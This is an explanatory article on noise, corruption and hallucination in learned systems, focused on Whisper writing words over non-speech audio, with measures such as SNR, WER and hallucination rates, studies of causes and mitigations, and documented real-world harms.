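# Noise and spurious behaviour in learned systems, and how robustness to corrupted inputs is tested

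## What counts as noise, and what counts as spurious behaviour?

In machine learning, noise is variation in data that carries no information about the task. Examples are static on the line for a program that transcribes telephone calls, and typing errors for a program that answers written questions. Most of the time noise only makes a system somewhat less accurate, but it can also trigger behaviour that the input does not justify. For example, a speech recogniser given a recording of a fan in an empty room may write a complete, grammatical sentence, and a reader who has only the transcript cannot know that nobody spoke.

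### Learned systems and where noise gets in

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from a programmer's rules. Training sets the system's parameters, which are a large collection of adjustable numbers. An algorithm runs the system on an example, compares the output with the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example, often many millions of times. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the system applies them to inputs that were not among the examples.

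Noise can enter a learned system at four points. The most obvious is the input during use, such as a blurred photograph or a call from a windy street. The other three are in training. Many systems learn from labels, the answers that people or other programs attach to the examples, and some labels are wrong (label noise). Others learn from a reward, a score for how good an output was. For example, a language model training on mathematics problems may be scored by an automatic checker, which can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Finally, language models train on a huge body of text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that text can contain garbled pages and strings of random characters.

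How long noise affects a system depends on where it enters. Noise in an input affects only one output, but noise in a label, a reward or the training text changes the parameters, so it can affect answers to clean inputs long afterwards.

### Random noise, systematic noise and attacks

Random noise is independent from example to example, like the jitter of a bathroom scale that reads a little high or low at each weighing. Systematic noise repeats the same error in the same circumstances, like a scale that reads two kilograms heavy every time. Averaging repeated readings reduces the error from jitter. The typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings cut it to a tenth. The two-kilogram error remains after averaging because it is the same in every reading.

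In training data too, the effect of errors depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 photographs of dogs and that 100 of them have the wrong label. If the errors fall on random dogs and are scattered over a hundred other categories, each of those categories gets about one dog photograph, while 900 are still labelled correctly, and the errors tend to average out. If the 100 mislabelled photographs are instead all the huskies in the set, and all are labelled "wolf", the share of wrong labels is still 10%, but a system that fits the data well will call huskies wolves. Even random errors may not average out in a category with very few examples, such as three.

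Corruption is a broader term than noise. It covers any random or systematic damage to an input or a training example, unless someone chose the damage to fool the system. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives everyday causes for images: grain in low light, bit errors, a camera that moves too quickly, frost on the lens, fog, and lossy compression. Grain differs from pixel to pixel, unlike fog, which can hide the whole object.

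An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change to an input that a person or an algorithm searched for because it makes the system err. A spammer who tries one odd spelling after another until a message gets past the filter is doing such a search by hand. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Noise has no attacker, so most of these categories do not apply to it, though the damage can look much the same. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary non-speech sounds through Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser, and described the failures as "accidental" adversarial examples.

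Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs are corrupted, though much of the literature uses the word for resistance to attacks. The two properties are mathematically different. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average of P(f(c(x)) = y), the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label, over corruptions c weighted by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum, the worst result for f(x + δ) over all changes δ smaller than a fixed limit. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly under 999 of 1,000 equally likely patterns of grain, all within that limit. Its average-case score on that photograph is 99.9%, but it fails in the worst case.

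### Degraded answers, changed decisions, spurious behaviour

Noise can affect an output in three ways. In the mildest case, the system gives a degraded version of the right answer. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives an example in which a speaker says "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" and the recogniser writes "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch". The transcript is wrong, but the errors sound like the original words, and someone who knows the context could probably correct them.

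A changed decision is a switch from one answer to another, say from "toucan" to "pelican", or from "see a doctor today" to "rest at home". We can detect one by comparing the system's answers before and after the damage, without knowing the right answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often this happens with the flip probability. For most kinds of image change, they build a sequence of more than 30 frames from one picture, for instance by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and count how often the classifier's label differs between one frame and the next. A label that changes at 3 of 30 steps gives a flip probability of 10%. A flip can go from wrong to right, so the flip probability measures stability rather than accuracy.

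Spurious behaviour is output with no basis in the input. In another example from Frieske and Shi, the speaker says "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", but the transcript begins "will you let annabel ask her" and continues for several more lines of dialogue. Confusing similar sounds does not explain this error.

Most researchers call this hallucination, but they define it differently. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) includes any generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Frieske and Shi require the text to be both fluent and unrelated in meaning to the speech, which excludes cases where a recogniser gets stuck and writes "ay ay ay ay". Barański and colleagues count such loops as hallucinations. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) excludes loops but includes significant changes of meaning.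 By that last rule, turning "can" into "can't" counts as a hallucination because it reverses the meaning, even though the cause may be an ordinary mishearing.

"No basis in the input" seems the more useful test, because it depends on where the output came from rather than how fluent or harmful it is. By that test, the surplus repetitions are spurious but the misheard "can't" is not. The test is hard to apply to real speech because somebody has to judge whether a strange phrase has some remote phonetic link to the recording. Barański and colleagues avoided this problem by using only audio in which nobody speaks, so any words the recogniser writes are invented.

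### Signal-to-noise ratio

The standard measure of how noisy a recording is, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), divides the power of the wanted signal by the power of the noise. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit:

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (signal power / noise power)

A ratio of x decibels equals a plain power ratio of 10^(x/10). Barański and colleagues added sounds to speech at 9 dB, so the speech had 10^0.9, or about 7.9, times the power of the noise.

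Hearing research gives a sense of how hard it is to understand speech at these signal-to-noise ratios. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* used sentences played over a recording of a busy café, and treated +20 dB as easy, +10 dB as medium and +4 dB as hard. *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss*, a South African study, reports that listeners with normal hearing recognise half of the keywords at −1 dB, where the noise is slightly stronger than the speech.

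| SNR | Speech power divided by noise power | What it is like |
|---|---|---|
| +20 dB | 100 | café, easy listening |
| +10 dB | 10 | café, medium |
| +9 dB | 7.9 | the level Barański and colleagues used |
| +4 dB | 2.5 | café, hard |
| 0 dB | 1 | speech and noise equally strong |
| −1 dB | 0.8 | normal hearing catches half the keywords |

So 9 dB is close to the medium café and is not an extreme condition. A single SNR figure is usually an average over a recording, and it does not distinguish a steady hum from a barking dog, or noise during speech from noise in the pauses. If a recording contains no speech, the signal power is zero and the formula gives minus infinity, however loud the noise is.

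### Word error rate

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the words that the speaker actually said, using as few edits as possible, and counts three kinds of mistake: words replaced by others (S, for substitutions), words left out (D, for deletions) and words added (I, for insertions). With N for the number of words spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

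In the "millimeter" example, the speaker said eight words. The transcript contains two substitutions, one for "millimeter" and one for "fifth", and two extra words, so the WER is 4/8, or 50%.

The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. Suppose someone says "please call me back tomorrow", and the recogniser gets all five words right but then adds "thank you very much for watching". The transcript has six insertions and no substitutions or deletions, so its WER is 6/5, or 120%. An empty transcript of the same recording would have five deletions and a WER of 100%, so it would score better than the transcript that contains the whole message and a false ending.

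A WER above 100% means that the recogniser inserted more words than it got right. Barański and colleagues measured a WER of 104.8% for Whisper on short spoken clips with unrelated sounds placed before the speech, after it, or both.

When the word error rate is below 100%, it is much less informative about what went wrong. Suppose a speaker says "take the tablets with plain water". A recogniser that writes "plane" for "plain" makes one error in six words. So does one that inserts "ten" before "tablets", although it has made up a dose. Frieske and Shi reached the same conclusion from trained models, finding that word error rates do not separate a recogniser that tends to invent text from one that merely mishears.

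### Scoring a recogniser when nobody speaks

On a recording without speech WER does not just mislead, it ceases to exist. N is zero, there is nothing to substitute or delete, and the formula divides the number of invented words by zero. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, point out that the insertion error rate, a related measure which counts only added words, breaks down for the same reason. They therefore score whole clips:

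hallucination rate = clips with any text in the transcript / all clips

This is easy to compute and needs no judgement about meaning, but it treats all invented text alike. When Wang and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music, it produced text for 99.97% of them. But the text was just "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

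The definition of "any text" matters a great deal. *AURA* (2026) keeps two counts, a raw one in which a single punctuation mark is enough and another taken after the transcript has been through a text normaliser. Such counts can differ widely. In Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper large-v3 produced some text for all 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, but produced words for only 61.9% of them.

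Hallucination rates also depend on filters, so a rate is close to meaningless without the rule used to count hallucinations. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and its usual settings discard the transcript when that estimate is high. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, left this filter on and found that Whisper produced text for 76.08% of the same city sounds. The filter probably explains a large part of the gap between this figure and 99.97%, though the two groups may have differed in other settings too.

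A low rate isn't enough by itself either, since a recogniser that never writes anything scores zero. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala therefore also report how often the filter discards real speech. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) sets seven WER limits for different kinds of speech, and also requires every transcript to be empty on a fixed set of silent and noisy clips. That requirement is strict, and not only for Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognisers produced text on 25.2% to 35.5% of noise-only files.

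The first question is when noise in an input, such as a stray sound, a typing error or a grainy picture, only makes an answer worse, when it changes a decision, and when it leads the system to produce something with no basis at all. The second is what noise does in training, where random errors may cancel out and repeated ones may appear in the system's behaviour.

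## Can a stray sound make a speech recogniser write words nobody said?

It can, even if the sound doesn't resemble speech. Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser that most of this research studies, has transcribed a car horn as "the train is coming up" and a rooster as "i'm the best", in examples that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala collected. Far more often it writes "thank you". These transcripts raise the question of why the recogniser writes anything when nobody has spoken, and the separate question of where the particular words come from.

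### From sound to text in Whisper

Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time. It pads a shorter recording with silence and splits a longer one into successive windows. Each window becomes a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. A neural network called the encoder converts the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that describe short stretches of the sound. A second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. In large-v3, the version most of the studies below used, each network has 32 layers.

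For every new token the decoder draws on two sources. Cross-attention brings in the encoder's description of the sound, and self-attention brings in the tokens already written. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest setting, greedy decoding, Whisper adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the calculation until the most probable token is a marker for the end of the transcript. For audio x and tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole transcript is

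P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Using the earlier text helps the decoder choose between words that sound the same, such as "write" and "right", which only the surrounding words can distinguish. But it also teaches the decoder a lot about which words usually follow which, and those patterns do not depend on the recording.

Bayes' rule shows what happens as the sound becomes less informative. For a candidate transcript y,

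P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

Here P(y) is how common the text is in general, and P(x | y) is how likely this recording would be if somebody had said that text. Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but a well-trained recogniser should behave roughly as if it did. With clear speech, P(x | y) is vastly larger for the right transcript than for any other, so how common the text is hardly matters. If the recording is of a humming fan, P(x | y) is tiny for every sentence and differs little between them, so common sentences end up more probable than rare ones.

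However, the recogniser can also choose an empty transcript, and a fan's hum alone is much more likely when nobody is speaking. A recogniser that had learned this properly would write nothing. So weak acoustic evidence explains why invented text is fluent and commonplace, but not why the recogniser writes anything.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Transcription* that Whisper's decoder can write fluent text that doesn't match the audio. They skipped the encoder's last layers and passed the output of an earlier layer to the decoder. The decoder mostly produced nothing, or stray punctuation, when that output came from the earliest layers. When it came from roughly the 20th to the 27th layer, the decoder sometimes began with the right words and then continued with something unrelated. For example, one speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and went on about having been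 agitated all day, but the transcript read "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

Whisper's no-speech filter is meant to discard text written over noise. It uses the decoder's own estimate of the probability of a special no-speech token. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives the default rule: the filter discards text only if the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. Text that the decoder produces with high confidence therefore survives, however high the no-speech probability. Stock phrases easily reach that confidence, because once the decoder has written "thanks for", it gives "watching" a very high probability.

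### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański and colleagues ran the largest test, with 301,317 files. Most were clips from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos. The rest came from three smaller sound libraries, apart from 9,301 files of artificial noise and silence. The researchers had already excluded every file whose tags suggested speech, voices or singing. They had also excluded all music, because the tags did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. Whisper large-v3 still wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%. A few files may have contained speech that the tags missed, but these could hardly account for so many transcripts.

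The invented transcripts were repetitive. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of them and "thanks for watching" another 10.32%, and the ten most common texts made up just over half. About 40,000 texts appeared only once. Some of the text was related to the sound. "Meow" accounted for 0.48% of the transcripts, presumably over recordings of cats, and animal noises often produced repeated words such as "woof". Such captions are wrong as transcripts, but they are not spurious in the sense of having no basis in the input.

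The kind of sound made only a modest difference. Among 8,272 AudioSet clips, the share with invented text ranged from 31.4% for background and environmental sound to 48.9% for sounds whose source is ambiguous. Length seemed to matter more. The researchers took 200 files and cut or repeated them to set durations:

| Length of clip | Clips with invented text | Share of that text among the 30 commonest phrases |
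|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

Very short and very long clips gave the most text, mostly the stock phrases. Barański and colleagues do not explain why clips of intermediate length gave less. The exact figures should be read with some caution because the 200 files were not typical. At their original lengths they produced text 70.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the whole collection. The AudioSet clips, also ten seconds long, gave text three or four times as often as the ten-second clips in this test. It seems safer to conclude that the sound does not determine the words, since when Whisper wrote something for a shortened or lengthened file, the text matched that for the original file in less than a third of cases.

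A pause in a real conversation is a more practical test than a recording with no speech. The researchers took 80 spoken clips, about ten seconds long on average, that Whisper transcribed perfectly. They added unrelated sounds before the speech, after it, or on both sides, and counted a failure when the transcript contained a loop or a phrase from their list of typical inventions. The failure rate rose with the length of the added sound, from 0.3% of files at one second to 11.9% at ten, 27.8% at twenty and 44.5% at thirty. Laying noise over the speech as well made little difference, with failures in 46.1% of files at thirty seconds. Noise over the speech with no padding caused failures in only 0.3%, so at this moderate noise level (9 dB) the failures came mainly from the stretches without words.

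The rate rose noticeably once a file exceeded 30 seconds. Barański and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra rules Whisper applies when it has to join several windows. Another, simpler cause may be that when 30 seconds of noise precede the speech, the first window contains only noise, which is when the recogniser is most likely to output words nobody said.

Replacing the sounds with pure silence reduced failures only slightly, from 21.1% of files to 17.1%. The stock phrases appeared in a larger share of those failures, 67.5% instead of 21.6%. Whisper can therefore invent text when given a stray sound, but it can also do so when given silence.

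### Did video subtitles teach the phrases?

The usual explanation for "thanks for watching" is that Whisper learned it from subtitles. OpenAI trained the original model on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the text that came with it, and nobody checked by hand that the two matched. Many videos end with music or silence while the subtitles thank the viewer or credit a translator. If enough of these endings were in the training data, Whisper was repeatedly trained to transcribe wordless audio as the same few lines. This label noise would be systematic, because the errors would all favour those lines.

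The phrase list supports this account. It includes "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling platform, "transcript emily beynon" and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". People type credits like the first two at the end of subtitle files but rarely say them aloud, so captions are by far the most likely source. Training on such captions also resolves the question left open in the discussion of Bayes' rule, because a recogniser that has often been given text paired with silence learns to output text for silence.

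Judging by the phrase list alone, subtitles are a convincing source for perhaps a seventh of the invented text and a possible source for much of the rest. The Amara credit makes up 0.46% of the invented text, and the two phrases that end in "for watching" make up 12.9%. "Thank you" is nearly twice as common as those two phrases together, but it could come from captions or simply from being common in English. The same is true of "so", "the", "you" and "oh", which add another 10.4%.

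No controlled experiment in this line of research has settled whether closing credits in the training data cause the invented text. Barański and colleagues infer the cause from the phrases, and Aparin and colleagues state it as background without testing it. A proper test would train the same recogniser with and without the closing credits and compare the output on noise, which would take data on Whisper's scale and a great deal of computing. The nearest evidence is indirect. When Wang and colleagues retrained a small part of Whisper on noise paired with empty transcripts, it wrote text for 15.51% of their city sounds instead of 99.97%. Training pairs can evidently control the behaviour, but this result does not show which pairs originally caused it.

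Qwen2-Audio, a model from Alibaba, offers a parallel whose source is easier to trace. It uses Whisper's encoder but replaces the decoder with a large language model. When Glazer and colleagues fed that language model half-finished output from the encoder, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, across English, Spanish and Chinese. They think it may come from RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors speak fixed sentences in different emotional tones. This too is an inference from the words, but few other sources would repeat that sentence so often.

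### Inside the decoder

Each attention layer in Whisper's decoder has 20 units, called heads, that work in parallel. Wang and colleagues switched off the self-attention heads by number and ran large-v3 on their city sounds again. Switching off head 1 reduced the share of clips that produced text by more than 30%. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced it from 99.97% to 24.10%, and on this basis they claim that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations.

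The three heads are 96 out of 640, because "head 1" here means the head with that number in every one of the 32 layers. The numbering is arbitrary within each layer, and nothing suggests that heads with the same number do related work. The effects of switching off different heads are also not additive. Switching off heads 1 and 11 left text on 70.03% of clips, which is worse than switching off head 1 alone. Switching off head 0 along with the group of three raised the share of clips with text from 24.10% to 28.91% and badly damaged ordinary transcription. The experiment shows that much of the invented text depends on part of the decoder's self-attention, which handles the text written so far, but it does not isolate a small circuit that produces the invented text.

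Loops seem to have a different cause. Glazer and colleagues took 102 utterances that made Whisper repeat itself and replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity recorded on clean speech. Changing self-attention made no measurable difference. Changing cross-attention, the link to the audio, in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and changing a single cross-attention head in layer 18 could stop 78.1%. Loops therefore seem to come from a fault in the connection to the audio, while the stock phrases on city noise depend at least partly on self-attention. However, Glazer and colleagues used speech, while the group that studied the stock phrases used noise.

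Glazer and colleagues also tested whether the decoder contains the information that nobody is speaking. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal values. The probe perfectly separated 400 speech clips from 400 clips without speech at every layer from 10 to 28, even though the selection of clips without speech focused on noises that Whisper had turned into coherent words.

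The probe result does not quite show that Whisper recognises noise and then ignores it. The probe used the decoder's state at the last token, when the transcript was already complete, so it may have picked up traces of the text as well as the sound. The text could have helped it separate noise from speech, because "Thank you" does not look much like a sentence from an audiobook. The speech and the noise also came from different collections, which may differ in recording quality. And a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

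### Steering Whisper away from invented text

Interventions can go further than probes, because they change the internal values and measure the effect on the output. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala collected decoder states for noise clips on which Whisper wrote text and for noise clips on which it correctly stayed silent. They subtracted one set from the other and found the few directions in which the two differed most. While Whisper ran, they then removed those directions from the decoder's state h in layer 28:

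h′ = h − (hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are four perpendicular directions, so the subtraction removes the part of h along them and leaves the rest unchanged. For many noise clips, this raised the no-speech probability above the 0.6 threshold, and Whisper's own filter then discarded the text. For clear speech, the probability mostly stayed near zero. This supports the probe's result that the decoder's state carries a usable sign that nobody is speaking. A small part of that state was keeping the no-speech probability too low to trigger the filter.

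Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. From 10,240 features, they picked the ten that best predicted whether a noise clip would lead to text, and shifted them away from the values that predicted text. Making this shift in layers 26 and 32 of the encoder cut the rate of text produced from noise on 26,963 test clips from 86.88% to 27.33%. The decoder was unchanged, so the encoder's representation of the noise must contribute to the failure.

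That fits another finding from Glazer and colleagues, who generated 700 sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote a more plausible word in 153 cases, and disrupting parts of the encoder with activity from white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those. Expectations about language are therefore present in the encoder too, so it is only approximately true that the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles language.

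All of these methods have drawbacks. The table gives results for large-v3 on the same collection of city sounds, along with the WER on clearly recorded audiobooks to check how each method affects normal use.

| Method | City clips with invented text, before → after | WER on clear speech, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
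| Encoder features shifted in the last layer (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
| Encoder features shifted in two layers (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Directions removed only if Whisper suspects no speech (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Directions removed for every recording (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

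The starting rates differ partly because the groups count differently. Aparin and colleagues keep confident text even when the no-speech probability is high, whereas Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discard all text with a no-speech probability above 0.6. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 95.98% and 76.08%, and it suggests that keeping confident text lets through a lot of invented text.

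Removing the directions for every recording made Whisper reject 10.50% of the clear speech clips as containing no speech. Removing them only for suspicious recordings reduced this to 2.86%. The encoder method did little harm to English but a great deal to Chinese. On one Chinese test, the two-layer version raised the share of wrong characters from 9.29% to 59.92%. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder, which had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

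### Speech detectors and phrase filters

A simpler remedy is to keep noise from reaching Whisper, without changing the model. A voice activity detector (VAD) is a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, so that only those parts go to the recogniser. Another option is to clean up the transcript afterwards. Barański and colleagues built a filter for this from their phrase list. They kept only phrases that had appeared more than four times and to which a separate statistical model of English assigned a low probability, so that the filter would not delete everyday expressions such as "thank you". The filter collapses loops and then deletes any listed phrase it finds.

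They compared the remedies on speech padded with new sounds that had played no part in building the list.

| Treatment | WER, sounds only around the speech | WER, noise over the speech too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC VAD | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Whisper's option to skip long silences | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| Loop removal and phrase filter | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero VAD | 8.0% | 10.8% |
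| Silero VAD, loop removal and phrase filter | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Most of the improvement depended on having a good detector, as Silero's advantage over WebRTC shows. Suppressing background noise did not help with the invented text. The untreated score was high even though only 21.3% of the files contained a detected hallucination, which suggests that the failures were long, with loops adding far more words than the speaker had said.

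The WER is the better measure of the phrase filter. Barański and colleagues also report that the filter reduced detected hallucinations to 0.0%, but they checked only for loops and listed phrases, which the filter deletes, so they would have missed any other invented text.

The filter also generalises poorly. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own version from a smaller set of sounds, and it lowered the rate on city clips only from 76.08% to 75.41%. No phrase list is likely to do well on those clips, because the most common output is the single word "so", and deleting every "so" would damage real transcripts. A list made for a specialised use can delete more. For example, Barański and colleagues suggest deleting anything that begins "subtitles by" when the speaker is a physician, since medical notes would not need that phrase.

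Detectors can also let a good deal of noise through. Wang and colleagues report that Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly on a standard set of environmental sounds. Detection still performed well in the most recent comparison. Using the detector in WhisperX, a widely used add-on, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found invented text on an average of 5.24% of clips across three sound collections, compared with 4.09% for their own method when limited to suspicious recordings. But WhisperX had a word error rate of 2.67% on clear speech, against 6.17% for their method, and it rejected no speech clips. For someone who simply wants fewer invented sentences, a good detector in front of the recogniser looks like the better choice.

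### Recognisers without Whisper's decoder

A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) recogniser labels each short slice of audio with a piece of text or a blank, then merges the repeats. Unlike Whisper, it has no decoder that takes in the text so far. An RNN-T recogniser, or transducer, also moves through the audio slice by slice, but like Whisper it takes in the text already written, using a small extra network called the predictor.

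If invented sentences come from a decoder that can continue a text without relying on the audio, a CTC system should fail differently. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, using a CTC and an RNN-T recogniser from NVIDIA. They bypassed one encoder block at a time and transcribed clean and degraded speech. Bypassing a middle block had little effect, but bypassing the last one ruined nearly every CTC transcript and most of the RNN-T ones.

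A language model judged 354 outputs from the experiments and classed none as a fluent invention. When the recognisers' last block was missing, 87% of the CTC outputs were garbled, as in "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and 98% of the RNN-T outputs were loops. Only 120 of the 354 outputs came from recognisers without their last block, as the total also includes control runs and a separate experiment on the predictor. Still, the lack of invented sentences in those 120 badly damaged transcripts contrasts clearly with the example of the man who needed the bathroom.

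It is less clear what the contrast shows about decoders. The RNN-T recogniser takes in its own earlier text, yet it produced loops rather than sentences, so access to previous words is not enough to make a recogniser invent fluent text. Both NVIDIA models also learned mainly from established speech collections such as audiobooks and telephone calls, where closing credits are scarce, so their better behaviour could come from the data as much as from the design. Sayed and colleagues also damaged the recogniser while it processed speech, which differs from giving an intact recogniser only noise.

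Wang and colleagues ran the same CTC model on their city sounds, and it wrote text for 13.52% of the clips, while Whisper did so for almost all of them. The four other recognisers mentioned earlier wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files, so Whisper is an extreme case of a common fault. Writing a polite, complete sentence over noise, rather than just some text, may depend on a strong decoder, on captioned training data, or on both.

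### Audio language models

A newer kind of system joins an audio encoder to a large language model and answers questions about recordings. Its language model is far more capable than Whisper's decoder, so one might expect it to invent more words. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played models recordings without intelligible speech and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Ten of the eleven models answered less than 9% of these 192 questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio scored 6.04%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.14% and Qwen2-Audio zero.

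In response to one sample clip, Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio quoted the speaker as saying "Thank you for watching!", and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" Qwen2-Audio replied that the speaker says "Kids are talking by the door", the same sentence that Glazer and colleagues had elicited from it by other means. GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage on the rising cost of university tuition. Llama-Omni2 was the exception among the eleven models, scoring 99.93%, but on the sample clip it replied that it had no access to the recording. Its score may reflect a tendency to refuse this question more than an ability to recognise noise.

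*MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for silence from models asked to describe short audio clips. Qwen3-Omni-Flash and the Gemini 2.5 models correctly identified silent clips, while many others produced text such as "Thank you" or "I'm gonna be a daddy". The paper gives examples but no rates, so we can't tell how reliable the successful models were. Still, a language model attached to an audio encoder can evidently avoid inventing text for silence.

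Gemini 2.5 did well in one test and very badly in the other. One reason may be that digital silence is easier to recognise than noise. The wording probably matters too, because "What does the speaker say?" implies that there is a speaker, and a model trained to be helpful may invent one. Asking both a neutral and a leading question about the same noisy clips would separate the two explanations, but neither group did this.

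## What has misheard sound done in real use?

The clearest documented harm is a breach of privacy. In 2018 an Amazon Echo mistook a couple's conversation for commands and sent a recording to one of their contacts. Whisper, a speech recognition model, has also put invented sentences, some of them violent, into transcripts of real interviews. Hospitals use tools built on Whisper, so false medical notes are an obvious risk, but the evidence for that risk is mainly error rates, not known injuries to patients.

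### Invented sentences in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, is the main field study. It examined Whisper's transcripts of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talk about their lives, retell fairy tales or describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023.

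They ran every segment twice, because invented text tended to change from one run to the next. When a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", for example, one transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. They found invented text in 187 segments (1.4%) and in 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%).

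The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that comes out the same both times, and this recogniser often transcribes noise as the same stock phrases.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as invented web addresses, in 8%. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people.

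"Harmful" here describes the content of the text, not its effect on anyone. The category is broad and includes "Thank you for watching!" after a line about Cinderella, and "That's my daughter" in a story about a cat in a tree. A false statement about violence could do serious damage in a court record, but these were research transcripts, and the study reports no such damage.

### Aphasia and long pauses

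Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the cause was pauses, during which Whisper receives only background noise. Stretches without a voice made up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia, against 15% for the control group.

Within each group, however, the difference was small. For speakers with aphasia, the voiceless share averaged 42.4% in segments with inventions and 40.6% in the rest. For the control group, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%.

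The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It estimates that raising the voiceless share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.28. But longer utterances also raised the odds, and speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words per segment instead of 16. That difference multiplies their odds by about 0.80, which nearly cancels the effect of the pauses. Most of the gap between the groups therefore remains unexplained. Pauses seem to matter, but something else about the speech or the recordings probably does too.

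### Other recognisers and later versions

Six services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable invented text on the 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison is biased against Whisper, because they had chosen those segments for its failures. If another service produced invented text as often as Whisper, in 1.4% of segments, but not in the same ones, we would expect two or three cases in 187 segments, and none about 7% of the time (0.986^187). A single service could therefore have had none by chance, but this is unlikely for all six, so they probably did produce less invented text than Whisper on ordinary speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* later showed that recognisers from other companies can still produce text from noise.

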